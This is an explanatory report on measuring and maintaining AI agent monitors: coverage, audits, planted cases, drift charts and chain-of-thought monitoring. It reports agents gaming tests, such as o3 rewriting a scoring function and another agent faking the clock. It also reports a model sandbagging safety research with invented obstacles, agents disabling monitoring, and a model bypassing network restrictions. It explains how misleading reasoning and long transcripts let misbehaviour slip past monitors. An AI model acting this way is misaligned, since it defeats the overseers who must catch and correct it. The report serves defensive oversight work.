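At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every monitor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, spelled out its plan in its chain of thought, and rewrote the scoring function so that every answer passed. METR's own test had shown that a weaker monitor can miss even blatant cheating. An agent had replaced the computer's clock so that its code seemed to run a thousand times faster, but o4-mini gave the transcript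 a suspicion score of 0 and praised its legitimate optimisations.

OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports detection rates of 98% for reward hacking with GPT-5 as the monitor and 71–81% for sandbagging. A year earlier, METR had also named GPT-5 its best monitor, but METR's best result on reward hacking was 87%, so a better model cannot explain the difference. The rates may differ because METR released only 7,179 of its transcripts, which leaves outsiders with a different set. There are only about a hundred natural examples of reward hacking in total, so a few easier or harder transcripts can move the rate by several points.

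OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach that precision only if 3% or 4% of sessions had problems, more than 150 times the running example's base rate of 20 in 100,000. At that base rate, the same monitor would raise about 250 false alarms for every real catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where nearly every problem must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common problems are. The first conclusion fits the arithmetic above. The second depends on the base rate. One can estimate it from the share of sessions flagged:

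base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8.75% of sessions, the estimated base rate is 5%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 5.5%, the estimate drops only to 4.4%. In the running example, by contrast, the monitor flags 0.518% of sessions, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 0.52% instead of 0.5%, the formula would give a negative base rate. When problems are that rare, the number of flags is not enough to estimate how common they are, so people have to check the flagged sessions.

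## Checking coverage, misses and decline in live use

Testing a monitor on labelled sessions shows how well it worked on those sessions at the time. But live traffic has no labels, some of it may never reach the monitor, and both the agents and the monitor change. To keep track of these problems, developers can compare the monitor's logs with independent records of agent activity, review random sessions that the monitor didn't flag, insert known problem sessions into the traffic, and regularly send a test signal through the whole system to confirm that it still works.

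### Coverage

To measure coverage, a developer first lists every place where agents run: training runs, evaluations, coding tools, internal applications, scheduled jobs and employees' own machines. The list should come from records that don't depend on the monitor, such as logs from the servers that handle model requests, job scheduler records or bills. A list taken from the monitor's settings would leave out any place that nobody had connected to it.

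The developer then matches the sessions in the activity log against the monitor's log. Suppose the activity log shows 100,000 sessions in a day and 97,000 of them also appear in the monitor's log, but the reviewer timed out, refused or stopped partway in 4,000 of those. Coverage is then 93%, although a dashboard that counts connected sessions would show 97%. For long sessions, it helps to count actions or tokens too, because a verdict may apply only to the first hour of a day's work.

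Matching in the other direction tests how complete the activity log is. If the monitor's log contains 500 sessions that the activity log lacks, the activity log has 97,000 of the 97,500 monitored sessions, or 99.5%. It may be far less complete for unmonitored sessions, since a local setup that bypasses the monitor probably bypasses the usual logging too. Bills for computing can reveal some of these missing sessions.

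Published figures for OpenAI's monitoring coverage depend heavily on what is counted. In March 2026, OpenAI stated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly traffic from bespoke or local setups. From 21 July to 11 August that year, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee worked inside the company. Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that one of the main aims was to estimate what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored. The two had access to the code and the monitor's settings and interviewed about a dozen staff. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor did not run when an agent summarised its earlier work.

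OpenAI's 0.1% figure is for traffic outside the monitoring system's reach, so it is not comparable to the 10%, which is a share of the traffic within reach. METR's estimate, reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), is more comparable. It puts 99.2% of internal Codex traffic as eligible for monitoring, which leaves 0.8% outside. That is at least eight times OpenAI's figure, but the two estimates are months apart and may define eligible traffic differently.

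| Traffic | Period | Gap | What the gap consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents | March 2026 | Under 0.1% | Traffic outside monitoring, by OpenAI's count |
| Internal Codex use | Up to 21 July | 0.8% | Traffic not eligible for monitoring, by METR's estimate |
| Other internal agents using the Responses API, on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Up to 21 July | 6–25% | Traffic not eligible for monitoring, by METR's estimate |
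| Internal Codex use | May to July | About 10% | Eligible traffic that the monitor may not have reviewed |

The two kinds of gap add to each other. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor reviewed 90% of that, it reviewed about 89% of the total. OpenAI's March figure could have been accurate even if the monitor left about a tenth of the traffic unread. The unread part also came from sessions long enough to fill a context window. If problems are more common in long sessions, the monitor reviewed less than 89% of the sessions with problems.

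These estimates describe the system before OpenAI expanded it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the exercise did not establish the expanded system's current coverage, and METR has not verified OpenAI's fixes. The later claim that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools comes from OpenAI itself.

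Less is public about coverage at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to a comparison of three developers by Diario TI (2026), Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. Anthropic states that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it gives no percentages. It reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, which included the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models caused incidents. METR reviewed the report in October and pointed to areas of reduced coverage and delays in human review. It judged the risk to be low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

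The list of places where agents run also goes out of date quickly, because agents can start new workloads themselves. Help Net Security reports several cases at OpenAI in which a monitored agent launched a deployment with monitoring turned off. Calls from one agent to another can cause a similar gap. METR found in March that a bug had left calls to subagents at Anthropic unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A quarterly inventory would miss workloads that last only an afternoon, so the comparison of logs has to run continuously. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload, which is a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short.

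### Random audits

Comparing logs shows which sessions the monitor read. To find problems it missed in those sessions, the developer has to review some that it didn't flag. In the running example, with 100,000 sessions and 20 problems a day, the monitor misses two problems a day among about 99,500 unflagged sessions. An audit of a random 5% of these covers about 5,000 sessions a day and includes one of the misses every ten days on average.

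Each miss found in a 5% sample represents about 20 in the traffic. A typical month's sample contains three, which suggests 60 misses alongside 540 catches, or a detection rate of 90%. With so few misses found, the 95% interval is wide, from about 75% to 98%. After a year, with about 37 misses found, it narrows to between 87% and 93%. A month in which the audit finds no misses is weak evidence of improvement, because this would happen about 5% of the time even if the monitor were still missing two cases a day.

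Reading 5,000 sessions a day at 20 minutes each would take more than 200 people. Another model therefore has to do most of the audit, with people reading only the sessions it flags. If that model has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, people would have about 25 false alarms to read each day, which is about one person's working day. The auditing model should differ from the monitor, since the same model with the same instructions will tend to miss the same sessions. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was reading each coding session several times with different monitors, including older models.

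An auditing model also misses some problems. Hall and Thompson relate that when METR's investigators used AI models to read the Hugging Face transcripts, they could not be sure that the models' accounts were accurate. Testing the auditor on known problem sessions, preferably ones that the monitor missed, is quicker than having people reread sessions that the auditor cleared. Only about one unflagged session in 50,000 contains a problem, so a person who reads 20 a day would take years to find one.

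The developer can find more misses for the same effort by sampling some sessions more heavily than others. In the example, lowering the threshold from a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to one of 5% would catch about 1.5 more problems among 4,500 more false alarms. So the 4,500 sessions that score just below the threshold contain about three quarters of the misses. If the audit reads half of these and spends the rest of its budget on 2.9% of the lower-scoring sessions, it finds about three misses every four days instead of one every ten. To estimate the total, the developer divides the misses found in each group by the share of that group audited:

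estimated misses = misses near the threshold / 0.5 + misses among low scores / 0.029

Each miss found among the low scores adds about 35 to the estimated total, so the estimate can vary a lot. Leaving out the low-scoring group would make the estimate more stable, but it would also make it wrong. For example, METR's o4-mini monitor gave a score of 0 to an agent that had tampered with the computer's clock, and an audit of near misses would not have found it.

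OpenAI's 5% audit works at an earlier stage. As NDTV Profit explains, the company sends a random 5% of the traffic that its probes did not flag to the model-based reviewer. This measures what the probes miss. Let A be the number of confirmed problems among sessions the probes flagged, and B the number in the 5% sample:

estimated detection rate of the probes = A / (A + 20 × B)

With A at 180, the estimate is 100% if B is zero, 90% if B is one and 82% if B is two, so it takes a lot of traffic to get a stable figure. The estimate is also too high if the reviewer is worse at recognising the problem sessions that the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 80 of 100 problem sessions, and the reviewer recognises 72 of those but only 9 of the other 20. The probes' detection rate would appear to be 72 out of 81, or 89%, when it is really 80%.

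Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so this audit provides no information about misses in OpenAI's most sensitive traffic. To find those, an investigator or people would have to read a random sample of sessions that the reviewer cleared. OpenAI does evaluate the system using audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but it publishes no detection rates, so outsiders can't use the audits to estimate how many problems the reviewer misses.

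Developers can also use sampling to replace monitoring rather than to check it, as Anthropic does with the traffic it reviews at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 sessions and 20 problems a day would read 200 sessions a day and come across a problem about once every 25 days. Each problem session has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled, and a behaviour that occurs in 350 sessions has about an even chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Sampling at this rate can therefore measure common behaviour, but it is close to useless for stopping a single serious incident.

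Reports from people can also reveal misses. In March 2026, OpenAI stated that its monitor had flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 15, the miss rate could still be as high as 18%. Employees also tend to notice the more conspicuous problems. Researchers at OpenAI have used reasoning models to look for subtler signs in users' reactions, which often show that a model has failed to help even when the users don't realise that anything has gone wrong. This method can find failures that nobody had thought to define, but it has few reactions to analyse when an agent works alone for a day.

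### Planted test cases

Random audits find real misses, but slowly. A developer can also plant test cases by inserting sessions known to contain a problem into live traffic and checking whether the monitor catches them. Every planted case contains a problem, so each one helps measure how often the monitor catches them.

Suppose a developer plants 200 cases a week and the monitor normally catches 90% of them. Chance alone makes the weekly result vary, with a standard error of:

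√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A common rule in quality control is to sound an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors ("three sigma") from normal, which here means below about 84%. While the monitor works normally, this gives a false alarm about once every six or seven years. But if detection falls from 90% to 87%, the alarm sounds in only about 9% of weeks, so the fall would go unnoticed for 11 weeks on average. In the running example, misses would rise from 2 to 2.6 a day, adding about 45 before the alarm.

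An overall detection rate can also hide a large fall for one kind of problem. If the 200 cases comprise ten kinds of 20 each, and detection of one kind drops from 90% to 50%, the overall rate drops only to 86%. A separate three-sigma rule for that kind, with its limit at 70%, would have about a 94% chance of catching the drop in the first week. Ten separate rules produce more false alarms, roughly one every 40 weeks in total, which most teams could tolerate.

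A planted case has to enter where ordinary activity enters and pass through every later stage, including the queue, if it is to test more than the monitor's judgement. The developer keeps a separate record of which cases are planted, so that staff can call off a response before it disrupts anyone's work and exclude the cases from the count of real problems. The monitor must have no access to that record. Two hundred planted cases a week would add only about 26 flags a day to the 518 in the running example.

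Making planted cases realistic is harder, because the monitor may recognise a finished transcript as artificial, and a live agent may recognise a staged task. OpenAI warns that environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes tests in which a model, when asked whether it was being tested, recognised standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time. Developers can make planted cases more realistic by starting from real sessions and changing only the steps that contain the problem. They also need to replace the cases regularly, because a team that keeps adjusting its monitor in response to the results will eventually fit it to those particular cases.

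### Signs of life

A lack of alerts can mean that the monitor has stopped working or that there was nothing to report. The more often alerts normally arrive, the sooner a gap becomes suspicious. In the running example, with an investigator screening flags, people receive about 37 cases a day. If cases were equally likely at any hour, three hours without one would happen by chance only 1% of the time. But if critical alerts come once a month on average, a week without one is normal, and a broken paging system could go unnoticed for a long time.

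A simple way to detect a stalled monitor is to have it record a verdict on every session, including harmless ones. If sessions keep arriving but verdicts stop, the monitor has stalled. This check doesn't reveal faults that occur after the verdict is recorded. Help Net Security describes an incident at OpenAI in which nobody received an alert, although the monitor was still recording its findings and would have passed a check on whether it was running.

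The test signal therefore has to travel the whole route. For example, a scheduler could insert an obvious problem session every ten minutes, and a separate program could watch for the resulting alert at the end of the route and page an engineer if it doesn't arrive in time. That program should run on different infrastructure from the monitor, or one failure could stop both. Unlike the planted cases that measure detection, this session should be so obvious that a miss almost certainly means a fault. If the monitor misses even one in 1,000, sending 144 signals a day would cause about one false alarm a week. Waiting for two failures in a row makes false alarms very rare but delays the alert about a real fault by ten minutes.

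### Why detection declines

A monitor can get worse without breaking, probably most often because the agent it watches has a new model. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of one case. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. To check this, the researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this difference.

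Planted cases made from Sol's sessions would not have revealed the problem. The monitor could have kept catching 90% of them while missing most of what was new in Astra. Planted cases measure decline in a monitor's detection of known problems, so developers still need audits and attentive colleagues to find unknown ones.

Changes to an agent's prompt or tools have smaller but more frequent effects. A new tool may return output in a format that the monitor's software cuts short, or a new instruction may make ordinary work look suspicious. When a provider updates the model inside the monitor, the new version may give the same transcripts slightly lower scores, so a threshold that used to flag 0.5% of harmless sessions may now flag 0.2%. Keeping the same model version, where the provider allows it, at least lets the developer choose when to switch.

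Monitors that read the chain of thought also depend on the agent's monitorability, which OpenAI evaluates during training and before deployment. Training can reduce monitorability, because a model penalized when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to leave that out. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore keeps samples flagged by a monitor in training and leaves their reward unchanged.

The number of flags can reveal a rise in false alarms, but it is a poor guide to whether the monitor still catches real problems. The monitor in the running example raises about 518 flags a day, with random variation of about 23. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 0.8%, it would raise about 300 more flags a day, which would be easy to notice. But if it stopped catching any real problems and raised false alarms as before, the total would drop only from 518 to 500, which is within ordinary variation.

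A clear change in the number of flags can come from the monitor or from the traffic it checks. To find out which, a developer can run the monitor every week on a fixed set of old sessions. If the scores on those sessions change, the monitor has changed. If they stay the same while the number of live flags changes, the traffic is the cause. The agents may be misbehaving more, or doing unfamiliar but harmless work.

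### Cumulative-sum charts

The three-sigma rule judges each week on its own, so it ignores a run of results that are all slightly low. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls. The developer chooses a normal detection rate, here 90%, and a rate that would be worth acting on, here 87%. The midpoint, 88.5%, serves as the reference value, and each week the developer updates a running total in percentage points:

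new total = max(0, old total + 88.5 − this week's detection rate)

A week below 88.5% raises the total, and a week above 88.5% lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit. With 200 planted cases a week and a limit of 7 points, false alarms are about as rare as under the three-sigma rule, but the chart detects a fall to 87% after about 5 weeks on average instead of 11.

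| Week | Planted cases caught (of 200) | Detection rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 175 | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 172 | 86.0% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 177 | 88.5% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 173 | 86.5% | 5.5 |
| 6 | 171 | 85.5% | 8.5 |

In these invented results, no week falls below 84%, so the three-sigma rule never raises an alarm, but the CUSUM chart does in week 6. Its total was last at zero in week 1, which suggests that the decline began around week 2. The developer can then look up what changed around that time, such as a new agent model or a revised prompt. The three-sigma rule is slightly quicker to detect sudden large drops, and both methods use the same data, so it makes sense to run both.

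Developers can chart coverage and the share of sessions flagged in the same way. Both vary with the mix of tasks and the day of the week, and weekend changes would account for most of the variation in an unadjusted chart. Developers should therefore compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks, and each type of workload with its own past figures.

### Recalibrating and retraining

Once a decline is confirmed, the developer can recalibrate the monitor by choosing a new threshold, or retrain it by changing how it scores sessions. Retraining a probe means fitting it to new labelled examples. Retraining a prompted reviewer may only mean rewriting its instructions or switching to another model.

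To decide between them, the developer looks at both error rates. Suppose detection in the running example falls from 90% to 83% and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.2%. Raising the threshold would have the same effect, so the monitor probably still separates problem sessions from harmless ones as well as before, and only its scores have shifted. Lowering the threshold until the monitor again flags 0.5% of harmless sessions should restore detection to 90%. One day of live traffic is enough to set the new threshold.

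If detection falls to 80% and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.5%, the monitor has become worse at telling the two groups apart. Lowering the threshold could bring detection back to 90%, but false alarms would rise from 500 a day to about 1,700 if the curve keeps its shape. That may work as a stopgap while the team retrains the monitor.

Developers can check a planned update to the monitor's model before it goes live, rather than wait for an alarm, by running the old and new versions on the same planted cases. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 and the new one catches 174, all among those 180. The versions then disagree on six cases, and the old one is right on all six. If they were equally good, a split this one-sided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The same three-point difference between two separate weeks would be easy to dismiss as noise.

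A new agent model is harder to prepare for, because its sessions don't exist yet. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers approximate them with a method called Deployment Simulation, in which the new model writes the next response in real conversations that users had with an earlier model. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to estimate how often four GPT-5 models would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before seeing any data from real use. Where the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

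A monitor's developer could use the same simulated responses as a first sample of the new model's harmless behaviour and set a threshold before launch. However, the method replaces only one response, and in an agent's session a different first step changes all the later ones. The developer would therefore need to check the threshold against live traffic in the first days after release.

Misses found by audits are the most useful material for retraining, because they show what the current monitor can't recognise. They are also the best source of new planted cases for testing. The developer has to divide them between the two uses, because a monitor will probably catch a case it was trained on even if it hasn't learned to recognise similar ones.

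## Long transcripts and misleading explanations

A monitor's error rates depend on both the model it uses and the transcript it reads. Even when the workload is light, a transcript may contain no evidence of a problem, or the evidence may appear among hundreds of harmless steps, along with an explanation that makes a bad action look reasonable.

### The limit set by the transcript

If harmful and harmless sessions produce identical transcripts, no monitor can tell them apart, however capable it is. When the transcripts only partly overlap, a monitor can do better than guess, and the total variation distance (TV) determines how much better. Harmful and harmless sessions each have some probability of producing a given transcript. TV is the sum of the differences between these two probabilities, counting only the transcripts that harmful sessions are more likely to produce. It is 0 if both kinds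 of session produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

The limit applies to balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless sessions the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that guessed at random would score 50%.

best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Suppose coding sessions leave only four kinds of transcript, with these invented probabilities:

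| What the transcript shows | Harmless session | Problem session | Excess among problem sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits, routine reasoning | 0.70 | 0.40 | – |
| Ordinary edits, no reasoning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agent edits a test file | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Agent edits the grading script | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

TV is 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 65%. A monitor achieves this by flagging the last two rows, which catches 40% of problem sessions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The formula holds because balanced accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and no choice of transcripts to flag can make that gap larger than TV.

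If a developer can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%, the monitor in this example could flag just half of the sessions in the last row and would catch 7.5% of problems. Additional evidence, such as network logs, could raise that figure, but a more capable model would not.

### Problems that appear only in a comparison

Some problems are differences between two runs, so a single transcript may not show them. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies an assistant that serves several customers and must not give one customer's data to another. When a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, another customer's address looks just as plausible as the right one. Xu made a correct answer and a leak exactly indistinguishable (TV = 0) by drawing two values at random from a pool of four interchangeable ones and tossing a coin to decide which belonged to the user.

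The monitors were older language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu gave them four different amounts of help and measured their average balanced accuracy:

| What the monitor had | Single exchange | Session of 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| One transcript, with instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 55.9% |
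| Two actual runs and a comparison rule | 90.0% | 86.3% |

For the second run, Xu changed the other customer's data and repeated the request. If the assistant's answer changed too, it must have depended on that data. The comparison rule required the monitor to block the response if the stated value differed between the runs.

Asking a monitor to imagine the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, less often than a random guess from the pool, because the models mostly repeated the value in front of them. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the response, they did so in only 12.6% of cases. A monitor's confident verdict is therefore poor evidence that the transcript contained enough information to decide.

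Comparing runs can reveal other problems, as OpenAI's matched coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra did. But repeating a day-long session takes another day of computing, and two harmless runs will differ by chance. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless responses. Repeat runs are therefore best for narrow questions about sessions that already look doubtful.

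Monitors also fail when the evidence is plain. In another test, the leaked value was the wrong kind for its field, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. TV was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Xu then added one instruction, to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. For the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Before replacing a weak monitor, a developer should check whether its instructions name the evidence it should look for.

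### Session length

Xu also varied session length from 2 to 64 turns. With only one transcript, the monitors stayed at chance at every length, as the formula implies. With two runs and the comparison rule, average accuracy fell smoothly as sessions grew, but five of the seven monitors held steady or improved. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points. They were near-perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

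This result applies to monitors that compare two runs, so it does not show how fast the performance of an ordinary monitor reviewing one transcript declines as the transcript gets longer. The sessions were also artificial, and newer models probably handle 64 turns easily. But agents now produce transcripts of millions of tokens, and a monitor that passes a test at one length may fail on longer transcripts.

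A developer can measure the effect of length by taking sessions with known problems and adding harmless activity before and after the problem, to make versions of, for example, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Because the problem is the same in each version, any fall in detection comes from the length or from the problem's position in the transcript. The test also needs harmless sessions of the same lengths, since a longer session contains more steps that might be wrongly flagged. The developer should report each model's results separately, because an average over Xu's seven monitors would have hidden the two failures.

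### When reasoning misleads the monitor

Many monitors read the agent's chain of thought along with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the effect of this in a simulation where GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that the monitor missed 19% of the transcripts containing a violation when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

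According to Exame, OpenAI's system card (the safety document it publishes with a model) gives neither the number of transcripts nor the reason for the decline. The number matters because a gap that wide would almost never arise by chance with 100 violations, but plausibly could with 20, where it would mean about four misses against ten.

Exame also gives no false-alarm rates, so the monitor may simply have been flagging less of everything, including ordinary work. On the example curve used earlier for choosing thresholds, detection falls from 81% to 49% when false alarms are cut from 5% to about 0.5%. If something similar happened in AISI's test, a lower threshold would recover most of the lost detections. If false alarms stayed the same, the explanations had made it harder for the monitor to distinguish violations from ordinary work, and a lower threshold would help much less.

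METR found a similar pattern in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Diario TI reports that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had access to the chain of thought and about 50% when it did not. These rates are per action, so if a session had 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the monitor would flag the session at least once 63% of the time. However, the actions in one incident probably share one explanation, and a monitor that accepts it for the first action is likely to accept it for the rest. For the same reason, hundreds of actions from one incident provide little evidence of how often other explanations would mislead a monitor.

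*No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compares five monitoring strategies across five monitor models and two types of task. The strategies include questioning the agent and holding a debate. In reward-hacking tasks, the agent's reasoning could mislead the monitors. Blind debate performed best on average. In this strategy, other models argue over whether the agent misbehaved, and the judge reads their arguments but never the transcript.

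Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, more than half the gap between random guessing and a perfect score, but GPT-5 did well enough by reading the transcript directly. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained little from any strategy. A developer who adopted blind debate because of its average score could therefore pay for several extra models and gain nothing.

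An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. Exame recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Such omissions leave a monitor with less evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. A false argument gives a monitor a reason to clear the session.

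Counting mentions of the hint may overstate how often explanations are unfaithful. As Exame also reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. A monitor that looks only for explicit admissions could miss these cases.

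### When reasoning helps

Other evidence favours reading the chain of thought. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found it far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. Exame mentions further experiments, published at ICML, in which monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed when they saw only actions. thezvi notes that monitors reading both reasoning and actions could still catch certain sabotage and escape attempts even by the more evasive GPT-6.2 Astra.

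These findings are compatible with AISI's. Extra text can't lower the best possible balanced accuracy, because an ideal monitor could ignore it. Real monitors don't ignore a plausible explanation, so reading it can leave them worse off. Whether it does probably depends on how much the actions reveal and on what the agent writes about them:

| | Reasoning admits the problem | Reasoning justifies or omits it |
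|---|---|---|
| **Actions reveal the problem** | Reading it adds little but makes the verdict easier to check | Reading it can talk the monitor out of a correct flag |
| **Actions look ordinary** | Reading it is essential | Neither kind of review detects much |

In OpenAI's hint tests, the answer alone rarely shows whether the hint influenced it, so most of the evidence comes from the reasoning. In AISI's simulation, the monitor caught 81% of violations from the actions alone. Adding the reasoning could therefore raise that rate by at most 19 percentage points, but could lower it by up to 81 if it led the monitor to drop correct flags. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

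This account is still a hypothesis, since the experiments also differed in their monitors and tasks. AISI raised another possible cause, that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so GPT-6.2 Astra might accept the same explanations as GPT-6 Astra. AISI could not easily check this with another company's model, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full chain of thought only with OpenAI's models. AISI complained that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

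The cases in the right-hand column may become more common. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research on two properties that make reasoning less informative. The first is a model's ability to solve problems without writing its reasoning down, which improves with better pretraining and some architecture changes. The second is its ability to control what its reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase. Pachocki calls both imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also report from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

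### Splitting transcripts and carrying summaries forward

The simplest remedy for long transcripts is to split them into chunks that the monitor can read reliably, score each chunk and use the highest score for the whole session. Neighbouring chunks should overlap, so that a problem at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. An overlap of 10,000 tokens is enough for any problem up to that length.

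Splitting a transcript into chunks gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If a session has 20 chunks and each harmless chunk has an independent 0.5% chance of a flag, the monitor will flag 9.5% of harmless sessions. Keeping the rate for whole sessions at 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.025% per chunk. Developers should therefore choose the threshold using the highest score in each session, not the scores of individual chunks.

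A chunk can also lack the context that makes an action wrong. OpenAI gives an example from its long-running model, which had instructions to post its results on a coding benchmark only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The benchmark's own instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour of work, the model got around its network restrictions and posted there. A reviewer that read only the benchmark's instructions and the final submission could mistake the post for ordinary work.

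To preserve such context, the monitor can summarise each chunk and read the summary along with the next chunk. But summaries lose details. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. It is safer to copy the user's instructions and limits word for word into every review, and to summarise only what the agent has done since. The summary should also distinguish what the tools returned from what the agent claimed. Otherwise "the agent wrote that it had permission" can become "the agent had permission" two chunks later, and no reviewer will check it again.

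A structured record may work better than a longer history. Xu cites Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who studied harmful changes that an agent spread over several code submissions. Monitors that received more raw history were still easy to evade. When combined with other monitors, one that tracked suspicious links between submissions cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%, so tracking links is a partial remedy.

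### Judging actions and whole sessions

A developer needs both checks on single actions and session reviews, because the first can miss a harmful sequence and the second can come too late. OpenAI tested its session monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the long-running model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but a developer could reasonably rate one miss as more serious. It was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The test supports adding a session review but doesn't show how reliable one is, because OpenAI published no rates and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

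### Running two reviews side by side

To guard against misleading explanations, a developer can review the actions alone and the full transcript separately, and flag the session if either review flags it. In AISI's figures, one review missed 19% of violations and the other missed 51%, so the combination would miss at most 19%. If the two reviews failed independently, it would miss about 10% (0.19 × 0.51). Two reviews by the same model tend to miss the same sessions, so the real figure would probably be closer to 19%.

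The guaranteed maximum miss rate of 19% comes entirely from the action-only review. To find out what the full-transcript review adds, a developer has to run both on the same labelled sessions and count the overlap. Suppose that of 100 problem sessions, both reviews catch 45, the action-only review alone catches 36, the full-transcript review alone catches 4, and neither catches 15. The action-only review then misses 19% and the full-transcript review misses 51%, as in AISI's test. Together they miss 15%, so adding the full-transcript review catches four more sessions.

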